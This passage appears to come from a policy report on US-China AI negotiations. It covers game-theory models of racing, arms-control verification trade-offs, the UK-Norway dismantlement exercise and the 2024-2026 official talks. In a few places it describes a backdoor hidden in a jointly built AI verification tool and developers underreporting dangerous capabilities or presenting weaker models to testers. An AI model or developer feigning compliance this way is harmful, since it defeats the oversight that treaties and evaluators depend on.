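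To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.3 × 80, or 24. The table gives one country's expected payoff when the shared cost is low and when it is high.

| This country's pace | Rival's pace | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 74 | 44 |
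| Baseline | Accelerated | 26 | −4 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 20 |

If the countries would race without a treaty, the bottom row is their no-deal value and the top row is what a treaty to go slowly would give them. The difference is c, so in this model both countries would always gain from a treaty that held. The temptation to break it depends on c. When c is 10, a country gains 14 points by cheating on a rival that complies, so the treaty needs inspections and penalties. When c is 40, cheating loses 16 points. Even then, each government has to be confident that the other is complying, which is why Abraham and colleagues want ways to verify commitments in both cases.

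The model guarantees this shared gain partly because it treats the two countries as identical. Suppose one has an 80 per cent chance of being first if both accelerate. With c at 10, racing is worth 74 to that country. A treaty that gave both countries an even chance would be worth only 60 to the leader, so it would refuse. If the treaty preserved its 80 per cent chance, the leader would get 84. The follower would get 36 instead of the 26 it would expect from racing, so both would gain. The leader therefore has much more reason to accept a pause that preserves its advantage than one that lets its rival catch up.

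Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that unequal payoffs, private information and different perceptions of the risks could all change their results. They also assume that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. In the example, if a second country's acceleration added more than 24 points of shared loss, a government would do better to hold back even while its rival accelerated.

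In a repeated version, the countries also earn ordinary returns from AI in every round until AGI arrives. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, the baseline pace can be stable even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. But each country must then earn more per round when both keep the baseline pace than it would by accelerating alone. With c at 10, the gap must be at least 14 points if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving each round, but only about 1.6 points if the chance is 10%. This condition is hard to meet, since faster development would normally bring products to market sooner.

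The condition is easier to meet if each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. With this threat in place, a bargain is easier to keep when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because it is then enough that each country does better per round when both go slowly than when both race.

In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds powerful new weapons made possible by AGI, repeated play and the option of attacking first, and each of these makes the rivalry worse. Repetition therefore weakens cooperation under Root's assumptions, whereas it strengthens it under some of Abraham and colleagues'. In both papers, large shared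 dangers can change the outcome. When Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, cooperation becomes possible.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) go further and describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, much like RAND's coordination game, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, as people who want to race often assume, a race would also be more likely to cause a great-power war or end in a loss of control. In RAND's notation, whatever raises A would also raise c, whereas Abraham and colleagues set the two separately.

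How much a country would gain by developing AGI first is also disputed. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI would not end the mutual threat of nuclear destruction, so even a country with a huge economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that a country would still have to turn AGI into wealth and influence, and might fail. Both arguments imply a smaller gap between A and B, and therefore less value in racing.

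In the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. Experts can estimate what a race would be worth to Washington or Beijing, but a president who expects to win everything will bargain on that expectation. Role instructions should therefore state the leader's belief, and the organisers should record separately whether they think it is true.

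### Reporting a range

No model can reliably estimate the value of no deal as a single number, so an exercise should use several values. For a scored game, organisers can do much of this work in a spreadsheet. The table shows how many packages are acceptable in the AI example for different pairs of no-deal values.

| Leader's no-deal value | Follower's is 30 | Follower's is 40 | Follower's is 50 | Follower's is 60 |
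|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 65 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 70 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 80 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The organiser should publish such a table with the results, because readers need it to interpret a failure to agree. If a group had five acceptable packages and ended without a deal, the players missed a deal they could have made, and their claims about their alternatives may explain why. If no package was acceptable, the designer caused the failure. An agreement in that case would suggest that the players had ignored their instructions.

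Few organisers could run all sixteen versions with people, but they could choose three: one with many acceptable packages, one with only a few and one with none. They could assign groups to these at random and keep all other instructions the same. Before and after the talks, each player could privately estimate the other side's no-deal value. If the estimates barely improved, the players learned little about those values from bargaining.

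A free-form exercise has no points to vary, but its role instructions still describe what each government expects if the talks fail. The organisers can write two versions of this description, one in which the leader is confident of winning safely and one in which it fears losing control, and report the outcomes separately. For the scored example, the report could state that, with the follower's no-deal value at 50, both sides can gain from a deal only if the leader's is below 65, and no acceptable deal exists if it is above 75. Readers who think the leader's true value is 60 or 80 could then draw their own conclusions.

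## Can rivals agree on thresholds and testing without giving away secrets?

An agreement can suit both sides and still be impossible to carry out. Two delegations can quickly accept an "exchange of test results", but someone then has to decide which results to share, from which models, and how the other side can check that they are genuine. The evidence is inside laboratories and data centres that both governments want to keep closed.

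Even a government dealing with a company in its own country can lack this evidence, as the European officials did in RAND Europe's three exercises on AI-enabled cyberattacks. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute, and drew on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The criminals exploited a model called FlowGPT, whose developer the players' own government had publicly backed and funded. In the second turn, a competitor's open-weight model, which anyone could download, removed the players' leverage over that developer.

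The officials had no agreed point at which a wave of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis. According to Shamir and colleagues, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. National agencies also had no baseline assessment of how exposed power grids, hospitals and government systems were, so the players could not work out what to protect first.

The officials also had to rely on the developer's own assessment of FlowGPT, which the company might have slanted. They had their own reasons to accept a favorable assessment, because acting against the company would have meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a national asset. A government could use public funding and contracts as leverage to demand more information, but only from a company that wants the money.

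Beijing would have to rely on Washington's account of an American model, and Washington would have to rely on the company's. The officials in the exercises also found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis, and they debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks with potential adversaries. A country can set its own emergency threshold in advance without revealing anything, but to enforce a threshold that binds a rival, it needs evidence from inside the rival's laboratories.

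### The price of being inspected

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that countries refuse inspections that could prove their compliance because inspectors would learn other things as well. A visit to confirm that a military base contains no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. They consider fear of secret cheating, which people often blame for the failure of arms control, an incomplete explanation because a country can prove that it is complying by allowing inspections.

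A deal needs monitoring that is good enough to make cheating unattractive but does not reveal so much that the inspecting country would rather break the deal and use what it has learned.

These can conflict, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country has promised not to build a weapon. A secret programme would subtract 2 points from its payoff and have a one in ten chance of succeeding this year. Compared with the deal collapsing, success is worth 130 points to the country and an intact deal is worth 20. If nobody can detect a failed attempt, cheating is worth −2 + (0.1 × 130) + (0.9 × 20), or 29 points, and honesty is worth only 20. If monitors catch half of the failed attempts and end the deal when they do, cheating is also worth 20, so they have to catch at least half to remove the advantage of cheating.

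Suppose that inspections this thorough would also expose weak points in the host's air defences, making an attack worth more to the inspecting country than the deal. The host could restrict the inspectors until an attack was no longer worth more than the deal. But if they then caught only three failed attempts in ten, cheating would be worth about 24 points and the host would prefer it to the deal, so no level of inspection would satisfy both countries.

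Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three rivalries that together account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections, although it had no weapons programme left to hide, because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to be sure of Germany's weakness, while Britain resisted them for fear of revealing its own. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each side could count from outside the other's territory. They accepted inspections only rarely, when they thought the risk to their secrets was mild.

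Other scholars give more weight to domestic politics, especially to hawks who reject any agreement as impossible to verify. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks have this influence only because inspections strict enough to satisfy them would reveal too much. That is plausible for Iraq and the superpowers, but hawks who oppose the agreement itself can keep demanding more inspections.

For AI, the trade-off may be worse than their model implies. In the model, monitors can miss a violation but never raise a false alarm. An inspector at a data centre could easily raise one, since the same chips can train a new AI system or run an existing one for customers. If false alarms could end a treaty, honest countries would gain less from signing it.

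### Telling uses apart

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, have asked why some technologies are much harder to control than others. They look at two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely a country uses the technology across its armed forces and economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when they can't tell the uses apart. If the technology is also widely used, a close look reveals many secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty.

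In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies these ideas to AI and repeats the pair's comparison of missiles with biological weapons. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and looks like nothing else, so a satellite can find it. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. Nuclear power falls between these cases. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations could also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

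AI as a whole looks more like the fermenter. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair them or an army exploit them, and no one can tell from its weights which use the owner intends. Companies, scientists, intelligence agencies and armed forces all use similar models, often on similar chips.

Training a very large model is easier to observe because it takes thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of electricity, and cooling equipment that is hard to hide. Daley therefore places large computing clusters somewhere between the silo and the fermenter. To confirm that a training run had stayed below a threshold, an inspector might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. But the answers could also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security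 work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends putting AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military installations, so that close monitoring would expose less. Inspectors could then learn less by accident, although the separation would not make military models any easier to distinguish from civilian ones. Companies are building large data centres now, and moving them later would be expensive, so a government that might want a treaty has reason to consider their location before it agrees to anything.

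Better technology might not ease the problem. AI can search satellite images and chip records for an undeclared training run, but it can also combine those records with job advertisements, power use and published research to work out a laboratory's schedule. A host has to consider what a rival might extract from stored inspection data with better tools in five years. Daley describes a loop in which the host fears such inferences and restricts the data, so the inspecting side becomes less certain and demands more access, which makes the host more afraid.

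Daley wants designers to aim for "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system itself would separate the one fact the treaty concerns from everything else, and the host could check what the inspectors had collected and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined government.

### Four kinds of evaluation access

For evaluation access, negotiators have options between full access and none. The table lists four, from the least intrusive to the most.

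| Form of access | What the other side learns | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods, private results | the tests, and perhaps ways to get more out of a model | nothing about the other side's models |
| Exchanged results | reported strengths and weaknesses | whether the reports fit with each other and with public evidence |
| Testing by a third party | the verdict, and whatever the questions give away | how the model presented performed, if both sides trust the tester |
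| Joint testing | how the model behaves, and how the other side tests | how the model presented performed |

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) is the best guide to the risks. It considers four dangers of working with a rival on AI safety: the work might make everyone's AI more powerful, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. It concludes that research on verification methods and shared protocols is less risky than shared infrastructure or evaluations. That conclusion is a reasoned judgment rather than a measurement. It is awkward for negotiators because evaluations are what they most want from each other.

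Sharing test methods is often harmless. Two teams that write a benchmark together reveal little. But a good tester also tries to bring out the most a model can do. Telling earlier language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks, so a government that shared a similar technique with a rival might improve the rival's models. A test of a dangerous skill can also help someone trying to build a model with that skill measure their progress. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals work on less sensitive subjects instead, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content.

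Rivals have previously shared safety technology without giving away secrets. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised firing of nuclear weapons. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. Sharing AI test methods would give both sides the same definition of a "pass", which they need before they can agree on any capability threshold, but it would not let either side check the other's models.

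In the invented negotiation between a leading and a following AI country, the middle package includes an exchange of test results, which each side valued at 20 points. But a government that receives a set of scores can't tell whether the testers tried hard or whether they tested the strongest model. A developer that wants to avoid a limit has a reason to report low scores on dangerous skills. If the leader valued unverifiable results at only 9 points, the package would be worth 54 points to it, one less than no deal. Researchers are working on audits whose results an outsider could verify, and Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could develop these methods together. Such an audit could show that a score is accurate, but the developer might still have chosen a weaker model for the test.

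A third party could examine the model and tell the rival only whether it passed. The obvious candidate is an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Belfield proposes such an agency for AI but thinks it would more likely consist of American allies, without China, because the United States and China are generally antagonistic, China is angry over chip controls, and the West fears Chinese espionage. Such an agency could not be a neutral tester between the two countries.

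Both rivals might find it easier to accept a machine as the auditor. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that reads an organisation's private data, answers an outsider's true-or-false questions about it, and signs the answers cryptographically without releasing the data. The system limits the number of questions to stop the outsider from reconstructing the data. The designers calculate that a hostile questioner could extract at most about 80 bits of information per session, roughly the content of 80 yes-or-no answers.

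Eighty bits is far too little to copy a model, but a single bit can reveal whether a system has a military customer, and further sessions would reveal more. Rivals would therefore have to negotiate which questions the auditor may answer, as well as how many. They would also need to trust the auditor. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a government could hide a backdoor in a jointly built verification tool and use it to feign compliance. They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes AI auditors as promising but dependent on further progress in AI capabilities and safety.

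Joint testing lets each government see the model's answers for itself. The American and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together in 2024, but those countries are allies and routinely share intelligence. Rival testers might need privileged access to the model and to each other's testing systems, and either side could tamper with them. Even then, they would learn only how the tested model behaved, and the developer might have a stronger one elsewhere.

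The Open Skies Treaty suggests a way to reduce some of these risks. It let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory using only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. The host could inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own. Because the treaty limited what the sensors could record, the host didn't have to trust the visitors to ignore sensitive details. AI testers could likewise agree to use a fixed set of questions on a sealed computer that the host provides and both sides have examined.

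### Torland lets the inspectors in

Role-play can directly test whether such rules work in practice. Britain and Norway used it to test managed access, which means inspection under rules that let the inspector confirm a fact while the host protects its secrets. Their exercise dealt with the dismantling of nuclear weapons, where the host also has to prove one fact and hide almost everything else.

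*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), by Norway and the United Kingdom, describes an invented treaty between Torland, which has nuclear weapons, and Luvania, which has none. Torland declared that it would dismantle its last ten Odin bombs and invited Luvania to verify the dismantling of one. The two countries swapped their real roles, with Norwegians playing Torland and the British playing Luvania. This kept real weapon secrets out of the exercise and let each country see the problem from the other side. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium.

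The Luvanian inspectors first visited in December 2008 and returned in June 2009 to follow the bomb through several days of dismantling at a mock-up laboratory in Norway. The hosts collected phones and watches, covered sensitive equipment, issued numbered notepads and read every note before it left the secure area. The inspectors marked seals with random patterns of glitter and photographed them so they could tell later whether anyone had replaced one.

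They were not allowed to see the radiation readings from the bomb, which might have revealed its design. Instead they used an information barrier that the two countries had designed together. This detector showed a green light if it found the declared radioactive material and a red light if it did not, and then deleted the data. It showed a green light all four times.

Both teams in the exercise thought they had settled most issues during the first visit, but they still had to bargain over many details before the inspectors could start work, including photographs, serial numbers and measurements of the weapon. Torland gave way where its security was not at stake, then became firmer as the Luvanians kept asking for more. Delegates who agree on "joint testing" of AI models should expect a similar second negotiation before testing can begin.

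At the end, both teams were highly confident that they had met their obligations, despite what the report calls "obvious weaknesses" in the procedures. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised. Some of the seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal. More seriously, they could confirm that the same object had passed through every stage, but not that it was originally an Odin bomb. The two governments call this the "initialization problem" and did not solve it. AI testers would have the same problem if a developer gave them a weaker model than its best, because even accurate test results would not show what the best model could do.

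A further exercise in December 2010 went much less smoothly. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the British played the hosts this time, at a real site belonging to their Atomic Weapons Establishment, and the Norwegians inspected. The hosts' role instructions were to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help. They withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. Fire and explosives rules reduced the inspectors' time. The Norwegians left with an incomplete understanding of the site and could not work out a suitable inspection strategy.

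The two exercises differed in other ways, so the instructions may not explain the whole change. But the comparison suggests that the 2009 result depended heavily on a helpful host. The two governments concluded that only clear procedures, agreed in advance, can protect an inspection against a change in either side's behaviour. They also distinguish trust, which is a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence. The teams became friendlier during the 2009 exercise, and inspectors who like their hosts can mistake trust for confidence.

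Some findings from these exercises hold whether or not the players behave like governments, which answers part of the usual objection to role-play. For example, the seals that peeled off the walls would have done so with Russian inspectors too. The findings about cooperation are weaker because Britain and Norway are allies and the hosts had no real bomb to hide. Later exercises have involved more countries. Six run with King's College London from 2013 included students from Russia, Egypt and South Africa. In 2024, Norway's radiation and nuclear safety authority, DSA, reported on an exercise in New Mexico with about forty participants from Norway, Sweden, Britain and the United States. They tested continuous monitoring, which is meant to show that a country is not secretly making or maintaining weapons between inspections.

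An AI exercise could use the same method. A host team would train a small model in a working data centre and, in some sessions, secretly train a second one. An inspecting team would look for the second run with agreed tools. Afterwards, a third team would try to reconstruct the host's secrets from the inspectors' notes. The organisers could count how many hidden runs the inspectors found and how many secrets the third team recovered, which would measure both sides of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

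Daley recommends joint technical tests of this general kind before governments commit to treaty positions. Scientists did something similar for the nuclear test ban, spending two decades developing and trying out methods that later became part of its verification system. AI is changing too fast for such a long process, so he suggests short cycles of testing that could begin with unofficial exercises or parallel ones in each country.

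### Could anyone detect a violation?

Some critics think this effort would be wasted. *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the American think tank R Street, argues that an AI programme that complies with a treaty looks the same as one that violates it. Naval negotiators could measure warships by tonnage, but AI has no comparable measure. R Street therefore favours talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels with China rather than binding limits.

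Two earlier arms agreements serve as warnings. Japan left the naval treaty system in 1934 and then built warships without regard to its limits, after the other signatories had spent years planning their fleets around them. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme.

The naval case does not support the claim about detection. Japan left the naval treaty openly, and Coe and Vaynman consider the limits on large warships the most successful arms control of the period because spies could check them without inspections. The biological weapons case fits better, and Wasil and colleagues describe how defectors eventually exposed the Soviet programme. But that treaty had no formal inspection system, so the case illustrates the danger of signing without verification and doesn't show that verification would have failed.

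The opposite view comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers believe that superintelligence built with today's methods could wipe out humanity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Because frontier AI takes thousands of specialised chips, they think governments could locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how owners use them.

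This treaty would count the operations used to train a model, which are easier to observe than its parameters because training requires chips and electricity. R Street's objection, that nobody can count parameters in a way that reflects a model's capability, concerns a different measure. A lower threshold is harder to verify, because inspectors have to find small groups of chips as well as large data centres. If one chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would take about four months to reach 10²⁶ operations, and a cluster of that size is hard to hide. A hundred chips could reach 10²⁴ in the same time, and they might fit in an ordinary office building.

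Scher and colleagues propose using intelligence agencies, power records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections to find hidden chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests using records from companies that supply data centres and checking buildings for hidden rooms during construction, as nuclear inspectors already do. Informants may matter as much as equipment. In 2002, for example, an Iranian opposition group publicly revealed Iran's secret nuclear work, and international inspectors then confirmed violations.

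R Street's claim is most convincing about research. Because better algorithms can undercut a compute limit, the proposed treaty would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence. A few people with laptops could do some of that work, and outsiders might not be able to tell it from other computer science. The proposal relies on interviews and whistleblowers to detect such research, which would be difficult in a country that punishes whistleblowers. Monitoring how people use finished models is also hard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that checking every use of a model would probably require extensive access to data centres, and perhaps new chips or tamper-proof enclosures for existing ones. It says verification is expected to depend on low-tech methods in the near term.

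Scher and colleagues accept that verification might leak sensitive information, but they think the danger of superintelligence justifies that risk. A government that shares their fear might agree, but one that considers the danger remote would worry mainly about leaks and find R Street's advice sensible.

Daley examines a less demanding bargain, in which each country would declare any training run above a threshold in advance and allow monitoring of it, but could then carry on. The invented negotiation left out this kind of advance notice. Each side would give up surprise rather than capability, so cheating would bring a smaller advantage. The bargain would still fail if inspectors discovered an undeclared run only after the developer had finished the model and copied it. Daley also doubts that a country would join if it expected a short lead to become permanent.

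Negotiators would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, and technical experts can't decide that for them. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but according to Daley, neither number came from a scientist. Each reflected how much doubt a government would accept. Later that year the two countries signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection. Designers of an AI exercise could give both delegations the same estimates of how many hidden training runs each extra inspection would catch, and let them bargain over the number of inspections.

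## What the official talks of 2024 to 2026 show

The American and Chinese governments first met formally on AI in May 2024. By early December 2026 they had set up a dialogue, agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, and endorsed human control of nuclear weapons. They have not yet started bargaining over the number of inspections, and none of the published texts sets a risk threshold or lets either country test the other's models. This record is thin, but it is the only official bargaining over AI between these two rivals available to compare with the exercises.

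### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The Geneva meeting of May 2024 achieved little, partly because the governments sent different kinds of people. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2026) writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

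Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. A newsletter article, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with that agreement. Its evidence is no better than the evidence the funder of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had for crediting that dialogue's glossary. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026.

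President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but did not say what it would cover. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, named upcoming talks on "AI protocols" as one of the visit's three most important achievements, and said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Yet the official American summary, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. It covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and access for American beef.

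Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. On 24 September China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the latest round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, published a few days earlier, Stan (2026) pointed out that nobody had signed anything on AI since May, and that the chips Washington had licensed for sale to China were not shipping.

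Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, produced the first written terms. The Chinese version, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists AI seventh of the eight. The governments agreed to establish an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", to hold the next exchange in November, and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

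The American version is almost the same, but it calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted them, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump's stated reason was to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

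On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release. This is the closest the talks have come to evaluation access, but it is the least intrusive kind, since neither side would see the other's models or results.

Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips again. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. Back in Washington, Bessent announced that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, as covering "major" military operations. A drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would violate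 the first version but might comply with the second.

The Chinese account of the meeting, in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, contains neither version. In it, Xi says the countries should guard against AI's security risks and always keep AI under human control, but he does not mention military decisions. According to Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government had explained by 28 November how the military pledge would work. Until Beijing confirms the pledge in writing, it is safer to treat it as Bessent's description of a conversation than as an agreed text.

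It is also unclear whether officials held the separate exchange on AI planned for November. Neither Bessent's interview nor the Chinese account mentions one, and the September text may have referred to the presidents' own meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Should Washington trade chips for safety?

The Chinese delegation's aim in Geneva raised the question of whether the United States should relax its controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety, and the question has remained part of the talks since. Singer thinks Washington was right to reject such a deal in 2024 and should reject it again. He also thinks a grand bargain to end the AI competition is unrealistic and undesirable.

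Singer's alternative depends on a change in China, where the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results resembled his company's. If both countries fear that a terrorist or criminal will misuse a model, each already has a reason to discuss testing, and Washington need not offer Beijing anything in return. Singer would limit the agenda to extreme risks, starting with how to test for them.

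Bessent has given another argument against the trade. He calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using. On that view, selling China better chips makes the United States less safe, whatever China promises in return.

The best argument for the trade is that shared fear may be enough to get rivals to exchange testing methods but not to accept a binding limit. A limit on training would be a much bigger sacrifice for China than a meeting about red teams (groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave), and it might keep China in second place. In the invented negotiation between a leading and a following AI country, the follower gained nothing from any package the leader could accept while keeping its chip controls. A government that wants its rival to accept real restraint probably has to offer something in return, and China asked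 for chips.

Now is also a good time for a trade. Washington already licenses sales to China of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, so it could ask for safety commitments in return for chips it is willing to sell anyway. American chips will become less valuable as an incentive as China builds its own.

Supporters can partly answer the objection that exported chips cannot be taken back by proposing that China rent computing power instead. Chinese companies have already been renting it in data centres outside China. The United States could allow these rentals for three months at a time and renew them only if China kept its commitments on testing. China would keep any model it had already trained, but it would lose the means to train the next one. The November restrictions cover such remote access, so the United States is now closing off the most reversible concession it can offer.

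The main difficulty at present is that China does not seem very keen on the chips available. Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thinks China is many years behind. In the invented negotiation, a follower that valued partly eased controls at 10 points or less would gain nothing from the middle package. Chinese buyers might be keener on Nvidia's best chips, but Washington is least willing to sell those.

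Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips and export controls was still unresolved at Shenzhen. A chips-for-safety deal therefore looks unlikely soon. The two governments can compare testing methods without one, but the question of such a deal will return if they ever try to negotiate a binding threshold.

### Comparing the exercises with events

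Several things that happened in the official talks had already appeared in exercises, or appeared in them at about the same time.

| Feature | In an exercise | In the official record |
|---|---|---|
| Chips as a source of conflict | Intelligence Rising, 2020 to 2024 | Chinese demands in Geneva, May 2024; new American curbs, November 2026 |
| Divisions within one country | Intelligence Rising; Crisis 2030, 2025 | Treasury and Commerce differ over chip controls, November 2026 |
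| Misuse by non-state actors | RAND Europe's cyberattack sessions, 2026 | Bessent's stated aim for the dialogue, May 2026 |
| Early agreement on human control | American University students, April 2026 | nuclear weapons, November 2024; military decisions, by Bessent's account, November 2026 |
| A channel for AI incidents | the tabletop exercise in Dalian, August 2026 | agreed in principle, September 2026 |
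| Deadlock over verification | American University students, April 2026 | no published sign that the governments have discussed it |

The incident channel looks like the closest match, because both taskforces in Dalian asked for one a month before the presidents agreed to it. But governments have set up crisis channels since the Cold War, and a Chinese scholar publicly proposed one for AI in May. The students agreed on human control 17 months after two presidents endorsed the same principle. Ministers at the 2024 Seoul summit named chemical and biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors as a severe risk, so RAND Europe and Bessent could both have taken up an already common concern.

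Intelligence Rising's designers were right that chips would matter, but the game's recurring storyline, in which China seizes chip factories in Taiwan, was much more violent than anything in the talks so far. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation asked for a change in American rules on chips.

The official talks also showed divisions between American agencies. In RAND's sessions on AI crises, someone playing the National Security Advisor led the discussion. In the real talks, Treasury Secretary Bessent has been the main American spokesman, and the first AI dialogue took place among trade negotiators. The Commerce Department tightened chip controls three days before the presidents met. Bessent played down his differences with the Commerce Secretary, saying that officials were all committed to following Trump's instructions. An exercise with one player per country would have missed these divisions,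 and one that assigned AI to the security agencies would have given the negotiating roles to the wrong officials.

The exercises also prepared people poorly for how little the governments would try to settle. Designers usually give players a contested treaty or a set of hard issues and ask for a complete agreement. Trump and Xi left the hard issues alone and agreed on a channel. If such a channel were worth two points to each side in the invented negotiation, the leader would have 57 points instead of 55 and the follower 52 instead of 50. Both would accept it, and the threshold, testing and chip controls would stay as they were. A designer could easily add this option, and players might then take the small, safe gain and stop there, as the governments have so far.

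The roles were also partly reversed. In the invented negotiation, the leading country wants a strict threshold and the follower wants a loose one, whereas at the White House the follower's president asked for safeguards and the leader's president was reluctant. The second exercise run by the AI Futures Project comes closest to this, since a cautious China had little to offer an American side unwilling to slow down. Designers who always cast the United States as the party asking for safety will not prepare players for talks in which it is the reluctant one.

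Exercises also tend to give both teams the same agenda and, if they agree, have them produce a single text. In Geneva the delegations came to discuss different subjects, and after Shenzhen the two governments described the same conversation differently. Organisers could reproduce this by giving each team a different list of issues and asking each to write its own press statement afterwards. Comparing the statements would show the players how much they had actually agreed on.

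The verification row needs the most caution. The students' treaty failed over verification, and the official talks neither confirm nor contradict this result. The governments may have avoided the subject because they expected it to fail, or they may not have reached it. Since either explanation is possible, their silence shouldn't count as evidence for or against the exercises.

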